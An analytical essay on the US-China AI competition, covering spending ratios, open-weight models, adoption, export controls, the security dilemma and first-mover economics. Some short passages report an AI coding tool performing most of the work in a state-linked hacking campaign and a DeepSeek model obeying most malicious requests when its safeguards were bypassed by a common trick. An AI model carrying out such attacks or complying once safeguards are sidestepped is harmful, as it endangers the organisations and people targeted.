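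The Foreign Affairs article favours counting papers co-written by universities and companies, because these show research reaching people who can sell it. American researchers published more than twice as many such AI papers as Chinese researchers between 2015 and 2019. The article credits the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which gave universities an incentive to patent and commercialise their inventions. Chinese universities have weaker protection and fear that companies will take their ideas. China's official news agency lists the poor exchange between universities and companies as one of five main weaknesses in the country's AI. That admission is better evidence than the paper count, which ends before ChatGPT's release.

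### Data and robots

China's government can see much of what its citizens do and treats data as a national asset. Whether this helps build a frontier model depends on the stage of training.

In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the internet. American and Chinese developers use largely the same collection. Qian notes that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and that apps such as WeChat and Rednote keep outsiders from copying what their users write. The companies that own the apps also have little reason to share that writing with one another.

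In *post-training*, developers improve the model at particular kinds of work, such as programming, by setting it tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This takes specialised material, and a record of someone's shopping or movements doesn't easily become a good programming task. Most of the effort now goes into post-training. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67 percent to 7 percent. China's industry for making post-training data is at an early stage by comparison.

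A better argument for a Chinese data advantage concerns specialised models rather than frontier models. According to Minval's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which summarises a Foreign Policy article of October 2026, Beijing wants to use data from factories, warehouses and city systems to make them run better. Small models are often enough for that. A model that predicts when a machine will break needs records from many such machines, and China has more factories than any other country.

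China accounted for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, well above its share of world manufacturing. That figure measures how fast Chinese industry is automating, but a robot that welds the same joint all day may use no modern AI. The robots could become an AI advantage if general-purpose models learn to control them well, because China would have the most machines to run those models on.

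### Why America outspends China by 23 to 1, or 8 to 1, or 4 to 1

The United States is plainly ahead of China financially, but three ratios give very different measures of its lead. People can choose among them to play China's weakness down or up.

| What the count includes | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 to 1 |
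| Capital spending by big technology companies, 2026 | about $650bn | about $80bn | 8 to 1 |
| All AI-related spending, 2026 | $840bn | $220bn | 4 to 1 |

The private investment figures in Stanford's AI Index 2026 cover money that outside investors put into privately held companies, so they mostly reflect how much OpenAI, Anthropic and similar firms raised. Anthropic's latest round brought in $65 billion, five times what all Chinese AI companies raised in 2025. The figures leave out what established companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, and almost none of that would be included. Google's spending is also left out, but the American total includes giant start-ups that make up for this, while the Chinese total has no equivalent. The ratio of American to Chinese investment was nearly 12 to 1 a year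 earlier, which shows how much a few large deals can change it.

*Capital spending* is what companies pay for buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment. It includes spending by established firms and more closely reflects what goes into building compute. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, put Chinese technology companies' capital spending at about an eighth of the American level, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. An eighth of that is about $80 billion, the figure in the table.

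Because the team thought this comparison was unfair to China, it counted all AI spending. It projected that China would spend $220 billion in 2026, with $160 billion in capital spending and $60 billion for training and running models. So about half of China's capital spending comes from outside the big technology companies, presumably from telecoms operators, data-centre firms and public bodies. In America, the big four account for more than three-quarters of the total. Counting all spending therefore raises the American figure by less than a third but nearly triples the Chinese one, which halves the ratio between them.

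The wider count also has problems. Start-ups that train models usually rent chips from cloud companies, so if the total includes both the cloud companies' chip purchases and the start-ups' rent, it counts some of the same compute twice. And if the American $840 billion is capital spending alone, the comparable Chinese figure is $160 billion, a ratio of just over 5 to 1. The think tank also had a reason to want a smaller gap. A month earlier, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called for more public confidence in Chinese AI.

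For building models, the most useful ratio is probably between five and eight to one, which agrees with the estimates of compute. A dollar pays for more engineering work in China than in the US, but it doesn't buy more of the best chips.

The same team calculated that cloud companies' rising investment would add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026, while AI investment by all Chinese companies would add less than 0.4 points to China's. These figures measure the effect of building data centres, not whether anyone makes good use of them. Critics of the American approach would say that a country can build too many.

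### China's open-weight models abroad

Open-weight models are the best evidence for Schmidt's side. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads by April 2026, The Cipher Brief reports, and developers had made more than 180,000 other models from them. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that roughly 70 percent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models, are now based on Chinese models.

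Some national AI projects in countries friendly to Washington are built on Chinese open models. Rakuten AI 3.0 was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, and the Japanese government paid for part of it. People who looked at its configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that another Japanese government-funded model and Singapore's Sea-Lion both use Qwen.

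Chinese companies have ordinary business reasons for giving models away. Alibaba hopes that people who use Qwen will rent its cloud computers, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers. Z.ai earns most of its money by installing and supporting its models for other firms. The Chinese state has also come to see open models as useful. American export controls limit the chips that enter China, but Chinese companies need no export licence to offer a model for anyone to download. Xi Jinping endorsed open source in Shanghai in July 2026, and 29 countries signed an agreement on 16 July to found a Chinese-led AI organisation with its headquarters in the city.

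Downloads and derivatives are weak measures of use, though. An automated system that fetches the same model every morning adds a download each time, and a student's weekend experiment counts as one derivative, the same as Sea-Lion. Most importantly, American companies keep their best models closed, so nobody can upload a version of GPT-6 Astra to Hugging Face. China's 70 percent is a share of a market that includes few of the leading American models, and it doesn't count any use of ChatGPT.

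Price may also matter less than Schmidt supposes. RAND (2026) found that Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American rivals, but concluded that price did not meaningfully explain which models people around the world use. Language support and diplomacy didn't explain much either. Most users have a free version of an American chatbot and never see a price. But a company that pays for every request has good reason to switch to a model that costs a quarter as much. RAND's result is therefore stronger evidence against Schmidt's prediction for the general public than for businesses and governments.

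Not all Chinese models are cheap. Irene Zhang points out in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that Kimi K3 costs less than the American frontier models but more than earlier Chinese open models, and that the higher price burdens the poorer countries Xi was courting. Users who download the published weights avoid the usage fee, but they need computers that can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Open models also appeal to foreign users because nobody can take them away. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to disable both models worldwide. A foreign ministry choosing a model that week could see the risk of relying on a closed one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 days later. Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) reports that Z.ai's shares rose by as much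 as 48 percent and that Chinese state media emphasized the contrast with the US cutoff.

But open weights also limit what Beijing gains. If a government already has the weights on its own machines, China can't threaten to switch them off. It can only withhold the next version, and the government may then choose a rival's. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. An American company that runs Qwen on its own server isn't sending its data to China. Open weights seem likely to bring China goodwill, familiarity with its tools and some cloud customers, but not control.

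China may stop giving away its best models. In July 2026 its commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending model weights abroad, Schaefer wrote in Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. At the same time, Washington was considering sanctions over distillation. Schmidt's forecast depends on neither government intervening.

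### Who uses AI more

Rudd's claim is about use inside China, and surveys disagree about it. McKinsey figures from March 2025, collected by CSIS, show that 56 percent of respondents in Greater China and 57 percent in North America used AI regularly. These totals combine people who used it only for work (25 percent in Greater China and 15 percent in North America) with people who used it both at work and privately (31 and 42 percent). The larger work-only share in Greater China therefore doesn't mean that more respondents there used AI at work.

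Microsoft's figures from November 2025 show the United States clearly ahead of China in the share of people using AI. China had far more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is much larger. The total matters to a company that wants customers, but the share is a better guide to AI's effect on a country's productivity. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own software, so its figure for China is probably less reliable than its figure for the United States.

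The case for China often relies on government plans, and Rudd cited Beijing's ambitions. The AI Plus plan of August 2025 sets a goal of 70 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It isn't clear what the 70 percent is a percentage of. Treating these targets as evidence that China is ahead would be the mistake Qian warns against, confusing ambitions with achievements.

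After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the press reported that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rapidly adopting it. Within months, according to the Foreign Affairs article, analysts found that the adoption was shallow. Many institutions had bought a machine with the model already installed and had not connected it to their other software. A doctor can ask such a machine a question, but somebody has to type in the patient's details because it has no access to the records. Many small hospitals had no system that could supply the records, and some in rural areas still kept them on paper. In the United States, 95 percent of doctors use electronic records, which an AI tool can connect to.

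According to the article, American companies are more than twice as likely as Chinese ones to use cloud computing, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. A small firm that already rents its accounting software can get AI as an update, while one that doesn't must set something up itself, which few small firms want to do. The article also argues that central planning makes the problem worse, because officials pursue the plan's targets whether or not the technology is useful there.

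This is a good explanation of why adoption should be easier in America, but it doesn't show that American firms have changed how they work. Some of its evidence is old, and a 2022 index of cloud services that placed China in the bottom half of 76 countries ranked the United States only 17th. The size of the software market partly reflects American prices. China has also skipped a stage before, when it moved to paying by phone without first adopting credit cards widely. More than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, which requires no business software.

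The figures lean towards the United States for office work and individual use, though the data are from 2025 and one of the two surveys shows a tie. The robot figures for factories favour China. Nobody has a good comparison of how deeply firms in the two countries use AI, which is what Rudd's claim is about.

### If the best model stopped mattering

The United States therefore trails in electricity, industrial robots, patents and the spread of open-weight models. It leads in compute and, by any measure, in money. The evidence on talent and adoption conflicts, and China's advantage in data seems confined to industry.

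Qian argues that neither talent nor electricity would do much to help China overtake the US during an American slowdown. She is probably right over a period of months, because a country can't build a chip industry or bring home researchers who have settled abroad that quickly. Her argument is weaker over a decade, when China might have its own advanced chips and the electricity to run them.

More robots, downloads and everyday use would not give China a better model, so they would decide the contest only if having the best model stopped being important. Several writers think it already has. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the measure to watch is how broadly and effectively industries adopt AI, and that leads on tests confer no lasting advantage. According to Dünya, Howard Yu, a professor at the business school IMD, agrees with Jason Furman that many users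 don't need the best model. They must be right about tasks such as summarising a meeting or answering a customer's email.

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* extends the argument to war. It claims that a lead of a few months is almost meaningless because armed forces take years to absorb new technology, and that China can put its technology companies to work for the military much faster. But slow absorption is a problem for both sides, and the claim about China is hard to reconcile with Claude's support for American operations in Iran in early 2026.

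A few months also plainly matter in at least one field, cybersecurity. Someone with a model that can break into a system can use it without a new factory or a retrained workforce, and the defender must find the flaw before the attack. A free model six months behind is a poor substitute for this kind of work. Kimi K3, for example, could not produce the serious Chrome attacks that the best American models could.

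## The case that the US must stay first

People who think the United States has to keep its lead often cite cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and chain them into attacks by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

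The full argument goes beyond hacking. Its supporters word it in different ways, but it has roughly four steps:

1. Advanced AI will bring great military and economic power.
2. The country that leads in AI will set the rules for how the world uses it.
3. An authoritarian government would use that power worse than a democratic one.
4. Democracies must therefore lead. In practice that means the United States, because only American and Chinese companies are near the frontier.

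The conclusion also depends on the assumption that trying to stay first does less harm than coming second. Much of the serious criticism is about that assumption.

### Power, rules and repression

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claims about power in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects that with *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than the smartest humans, billions of automated scientists and engineers will make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

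His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

If a century of progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would equal the Gulf War gap. Today's lead of six or seven months would be worth only five or six years. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI began improving itself very quickly, because one side might have superhuman systems while the other's were still at roughly human level. He also thinks superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons, though nobody can test either claim yet.

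Anthropic is more cautious and says the competition has no finish line. But it expects a government to deploy a new military AI capability within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs only software, but much less plausible for anything that needs new weapons or retrained troops.

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, described a real case to a Senate subcommittee. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work without human help. This is good evidence that AI confers power, but the hackers used an American model, so America's lead did not keep the capability from them.

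The claim about rules has weaker support. Aschenbrenner relies on the history of nuclear weapons, where the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses if they agreed not to build bombs. But in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control and the Soviet Union refused. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, almost twenty years after the first Soviet test, and the two countries negotiated it together. This suggests that rivals may agree on rules more easily when neither is far ahead.

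The claim about repression has a clearer mechanism. Dictators have always needed enforcers to watch, arrest and shoot people, and those enforcers sometimes refuse. If AI watched people and robots policed them, a ruler would need far fewer enforcers. Aschenbrenner adds that a perfectly obedient robot army would never stage a coup, so a dictatorship could become permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities.

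### Lead and deregulate, or lead to make room for safety

People who accept this argument disagree about what to do at home. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for cutting regulation, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that September to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The administration, Vance and Cruz all treat regulation as a threat to the US lead, but that claim needs separate evidence.

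Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want the US to have a lead partly so that it can give up some of it for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may have to stop for six months, just as AI is improving fastest, to make sure they can control it. He thinks a two-year lead would make this possible, but that nobody would risk it with a lead of only two months. Anthropic similarly argues that in a close race companies will release models without enough testing, and governments will be afraid to require more.

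Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the US uses this lead to set rules and press Beijing to cooperate on safety.

In Anthropic's bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. American models are still better, but only by a few months, much as in late 2026. China adopts AI faster in its economy and army, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI around the world.

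The argument that a lead makes room for safety is incomplete, because the pressure to hurry falls on companies, and an American company's closest rival is usually another American company. Even with a two-year US lead over China, OpenAI would not feel able to stop for six months if Google was a few weeks behind. The companies would need a law or an agreement to slow down together, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. The plan therefore requires both keeping China back and the kind of restraint that Vance and Cruz distrust.

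Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the Chinese companies it wants the US government to restrict. But it gave up some revenue in September 2025 when it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

### Why supporters concentrate on chips

Chips are easier for the US government to control than China's engineers, data or power stations, which it can't take away. American companies design the best chips, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. Chips also have to be physically shipped across a border.

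Anthropic argues that a shortage of chips gets worse over time. A developer with more compute can run more experiments, so it finds better training methods sooner, and those methods let it get more out of the same compute.

The US introduced its main chip export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says they limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Rules from December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says the aim is to delay China's advanced AI and hinder its chip industry.

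Chhabra considers the limits on chip-making machines the most durable part of the export controls. China can smuggle or stockpile finished chips, but it would need the machines to keep making chips of its own.

### From the H200 decision to the rule on rented chips

Chhabra warned the Senate on 2 December 2025 against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Six days later, President Trump announced that he would allow the sales. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now review each application individually instead of presuming refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25 percent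 tariff applied.

Both sides in this dispute wanted America to lead. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and Jensen Huang had argued that a ban would help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. Opponents focused on how much compute China would gain. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* compares possible sales of 700,000 to 900,000 H200s with Huawei's expected 2026 output, equivalent to about 390,000 H200s. The sales would have roughly tripled the new compute available to Chinese companies.

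China turned most of the H200s away because Beijing wanted its companies to use domestic chips. About 600,000 ended up in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping, after selling China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the previous quarter.

The day before, BIS had issued a rule on chip rentals. The existing controls covered the sale of chips but not their rental, so a Chinese developer could legally use banned chips in a Malaysian data centre. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Suppliers also need a licence for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil,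 where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

The German stock-market report *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that allow a rough calculation of the rule's effect. China should have compute equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026 and was due to add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of that rented abroad. Tim Fist of the institute expects the rule to cut remote access roughly in half. If he means only the new rentals, China would end 2027 with about 2.7 million instead of 3 million, a tenth less. If he means all rentals, the cut would be about a sixth. Either cut would hurt, but Chinese companies could still train large models.

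The rules may well change again. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) lists Senate bills that would let Congress review chip licences and force allies to match American limits. Meanwhile, Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

### Do the controls push China to make its own chips?

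Critics say export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that once it has one, America will have lost both the customers and the leverage. Huawei has announced that its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying to make its own chips, since its Made in China 2025 plan and national chip fund are older than the controls. It also cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China's refusal of the H200 supports the first point, because Beijing preferred domestic chips even when it could buy American ones. But Beijing had also learned from three years of controls that Washington might cut off the supply again.

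Aschenbrenner was less sure about chips. He wrote in 2024 that China had a good chance of mass-producing adequate chips within a few years and could build power stations faster than America. He worried more that China would steal training methods or the models themselves, so he wanted American companies to improve their security first. Huawei's output has so far been closer to what Anthropic would expect.

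It is hard to tell how well the controls have worked. Chow recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more when the controls began, and by late 2026 it was about half a year. That drop looks like failure, but the three-year figure was a guess, and Epoch AI has never measured a lag above 14 months. Chhabra asks where America would be without the controls.

Anthropic calls the export controls very successful and says Chinese companies have kept up through talent, distillation, smuggling and rented chips. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with banned Blackwell chips.

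Anthropic may be right, but it can attribute a large American lead to the controls and a small one to the loopholes, so its forecast is a better test of the argument. It thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Washington does both and Chinese models are still only six months behind in 2028, Anthropic will have overestimated the importance of chips. Several Chinese developers are reportedly stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more, which is an early sign in Anthropic's favour.

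### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the *security dilemma* in 1950. A country that feels threatened builds up its strength. Its rival sees the buildup but can't be sure of the motive, so it does the same, and both end up in more danger although neither planned to attack.

Washington presents its chip controls as defensive. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

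The dilemma gets worse the more power AI is expected to bring. If a two-year lead would let America disable China's nuclear weapons, China has a strong reason to prevent that lead, by sabotage or even force. Aschenbrenner accepts that the temptation to strike first would be enormous. He wants America to gain a lead so large that China sees it can't win, and then to offer a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Anthropic also expects safety talks to go best when America is far ahead.

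But America would first have to get through the years in which its lead was growing and China could still hope to stop it. After that, China would have to trust a promise from a country strong enough to break it without consequences. Someone who expects less from AI has less reason to worry about a Chinese attack, but also less reason to insist that America come first.

The spiral has been mild so far. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". A week after the November rule, China held off from retaliating. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that it would keep suspending its limits on selling America minerals used in chips and weapons. The new suspension lasts only two months, though, down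 from a year.

### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

A government can be authoritarian without being aggressive towards other countries. The people most at risk from repression through AI in China are Chinese, and an American lead does little to protect them. The surveillance in Xinjiang didn't require a frontier model, and a model two years out of date can scan people's messages well enough to flag dissent.

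Anthropic replies that the harm spreads, because China sells surveillance technology to other autocracies and hacks foreign governments and companies. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the Communist Party intends, but argues that a mistake about a government with overwhelming power might be impossible to correct. That is a good reason to avoid a Chinese monopoly on superintelligence, but a weaker reason to insist on an American one, because the two countries could stay close enough that neither dominated.

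People who mainly fear uncontrollable AI have a different doubt. If such a system would be equally disastrous whoever built it, the builder's politics matter less, and a ruling party obsessed with its own power might be quicker to shut it down. Company practice gives some reason to doubt this. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model from that year obeyed 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. But these figures concern misuse and openness, and are weak evidence of whether Beijing would stop a dangerous project.

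### Who would control an American lead?

The argument that AI is dangerous in a dictator's hands because it replaces people who might refuse an order also applies to a democracy. American soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, and a president with obedient machines would need fewer of these people. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone with such power would be strongly tempted to use it. He hopes Americans will follow the wisdom of the Constitution's framers, but the Constitution's limits work partly because the people who carry out the government's orders can refuse.

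Supporters of American primacy can reply that the United States still has independent courts and real elections. In November 2026, CNA notes, voters gave the president's opponents control of both houses of Congress, something Chinese voters cannot do. This large difference makes a Chinese lead look worse on present evidence, but it might not survive AI that could do the work of an army and a police force. Laws would be a firmer limit than one company's objections, like those Anthropic made to the Pentagon, and Congress would have to pass them whether or not America was first.

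The word "democracies" may also be too broad, because the leading companies are American and the US government decides who may use their best models. Its June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 applied to citizens of allied democracies too.

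## The case for letting others move first

Few of the allied countries whose citizens lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could have built such a model themselves. Most countries will come to AI later than the United States and China, whatever they decide. Some people argue that coming later is less of a loss than it sounds, or even the better plan.

Whoever goes first with a new technology pays for many approaches that fail. Once an approach works, everyone else knows that it can be done and often has some idea how. The first mover's customers are exposed to problems nobody has seen before, and its sales staff have to explain what the product is for. A country that waits may therefore have the technology soon after the leader, having spent less money and hurt fewer people.

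Letting others move first works only if the follower can see what the leader has learned, has the skill and equipment to act on it, and learns the lesson before making the same mistake.

### Firms that went first

Business researchers have studied the question for decades, mostly by asking whether the first firm in a market does better than later ones. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the early work and found three ways the first firm can benefit. It can stay ahead technically, by learning faster or holding patents. It can take scarce assets before rivals do. And its customers may find it expensive or difficult to switch to a later brand.

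Latecomers have advantages too. They benefit from the pioneer's investments without paying for them, and face less uncertainty about what works and what people will buy. New technology may give them another way into the market, and the pioneer may be too inflexible to respond. Lieberman, whose paper popularised the phrase "first-mover advantage", has since become perhaps the loudest sceptic in the field, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

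Copying an invention costs less than developing it, though it isn't free. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by Edwin Mansfield, who found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate patented inventions for about 65 percent of what the pioneer had spent. They duplicated 60 percent of the inventions within four years. Followers have also become quicker. Around 1900, a major new product had its market to itself for almost 33 years on average, but between 1967 and 1986 the average was only 3.4 years.

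Most early studies found that pioneers did well, holding about 30 percent of their markets. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distrusted the data because the main databases included only surviving firms and relied on them to say whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52 percent said they had. A firm that had beaten the real pioneer decades earlier could honestly believe it had been first.

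Golder and Tellis went back to articles and books written when each market was new. They covered about 500 brands in 50 kinds of product, and had enough detail on 36 of the products to calculate results. Of the 36 pioneers, 47 percent had failed. The average pioneer had 10 percent of its market, counting the failures as zero, and only four still led. In durable goods such as video recorders, two-thirds of the pioneers had failed, which they attributed to faster technological change.

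They also looked at "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8 percent had failed, and they held 28 percent of their markets on average.

This comparison overstates the case for coming second because it sets pioneers against a group of winners. An early leader has, by definition, already beaten its rivals, so the many followers that failed aren't counted. The 500 brands were spread across 50 markets, about ten per market, so a brand chosen at random had roughly a one-in-ten chance of leading. Four of the 36 pioneers led their markets, or one in nine. On these figures, going first made little difference to a brand's chance of leading.

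Others dispute Golder and Tellis's count, in which Xerox is a latecomer to copying machines. Lieberman and Montgomery think Xerox pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47 percent failure rate was too high, because many start-ups go out of business when their owners sell them at a profit.

A country can also keep its lead in an industry when its pioneering firm loses its own. MITS, an American company, sold the first personal computers in 1975 and soon disappeared, but IBM, also American, entered in 1981 and became the leader. In fax machines, the United States lost its lead when the American company Xerox was overtaken by Sharp, a Japanese company.

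### Countries that came late

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron objected to Marx's idea that advanced countries show poorer ones their future. He thought that a latecomer industrialises differently because it is late, and often faster.

As Fishlow's 2003 review of the book explains, a latecomer can borrow advanced technology instead of inventing its own, and tends to start with large factories. Seeing what other countries have achieved also creates political pressure to catch up. But a latecomer lacks things that Britain had built up slowly, such as capital and skilled workers, and needs substitutes for them. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital. In Russia, which was further behind, the state took on more of this role. The further behind a country was, the more its government had to hold down people's consumption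 to pay for the factories.

Being late therefore gave these countries an opportunity, but their people suffered as they took it. Fishlow notes that Gerschenkron says much more about the countries that succeeded than about those that failed. None of these countries had chosen to be late. Gerschenkron explains how a country can make the best of being behind, which offers Europe some reassurance but gives a leading country no reason to let others move first.

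The blogger Scott Alexander goes further, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that getting a technology first usually doesn't change the balance of power between countries. Thomas Edison perhaps won the electricity race, and he got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country has electricity today. Alexander thinks the same is true of cars and computers. If AI is similar, a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up.

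Alexander doesn't discuss industrial Britain, the example that fits his argument worst. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) doubts that either the United States or China will get far ahead, but he points out that Britain's steam engines and looms helped to spread British law, language and institutions around the world. Germany and the United States did catch up, but not until late in the nineteenth century, so a follower can do well in the end and still spend decades in a world that the leader has shaped.

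### Does AI suit followers?

In the encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage*, Lieberman argues that a pioneer needs at least one of four things to stay ahead: technology it can keep to itself, scarce resources it can take first, customers who find it hard to switch, or *network effects*, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

AI companies have trouble keeping their technology to themselves. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson think the most important example is o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that extra computing before the answer would help, but nobody knew whether it would work on a large scale. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024,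 but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Some technology leaks much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. The leaders have stayed ahead for decades because much of the knowledge lies in factories and their workers' experience. AI developers need chips from such machines, so a country that quickly catches up in models can still be held back by a lack of chips.

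Scarce resources therefore favour the leader. Lieberman thinks taking them first seldom gives a large advantage in practice, but AI may be an exception because of America's large lead in compute and its export controls. Profits can also help a leader. Lieberman and Montgomery report that Samsung stayed first through several generations of memory chips by reinvesting the money it made at the start of each generation, before its rivals arrived. An AI company could do the same if it earned enough from its best model to pay for the next one.

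Customers, by contrast, can change models fairly easily. Arbel and Tokson note that many people treat models as interchangeable, and see few network effects in AI products. Lock-in is stronger in chips, because developers have written so much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. But that lock-in may weaken too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional hearing that Huawei's newest chips work more like CUDA, which makes it easier for Chinese developers to switch (Chan 2026, *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge*).

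Rapid change also helps followers, especially when buyers agree about what is better. A newcomer that offers an improvement everyone wants can take all of a pioneer's customers, whereas the pioneer can keep some of them if tastes differ, as they do between sweet and bitter drinks. Most buyers of AI want roughly the same things, such as fewer mistakes and a lower price. But rapid change also makes whatever a follower copies go out of date sooner. By the time DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI had already announced o3, a better reasoning model than o1.

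So conditions are good for following in models but poor for following in the chips that run them. Arbel and Tokson also argue that America speeds up China's progress by racing. They are probably right that Chinese models would improve more slowly if American ones did, but that doesn't make racing pointless for a country that cares about the size of its lead.

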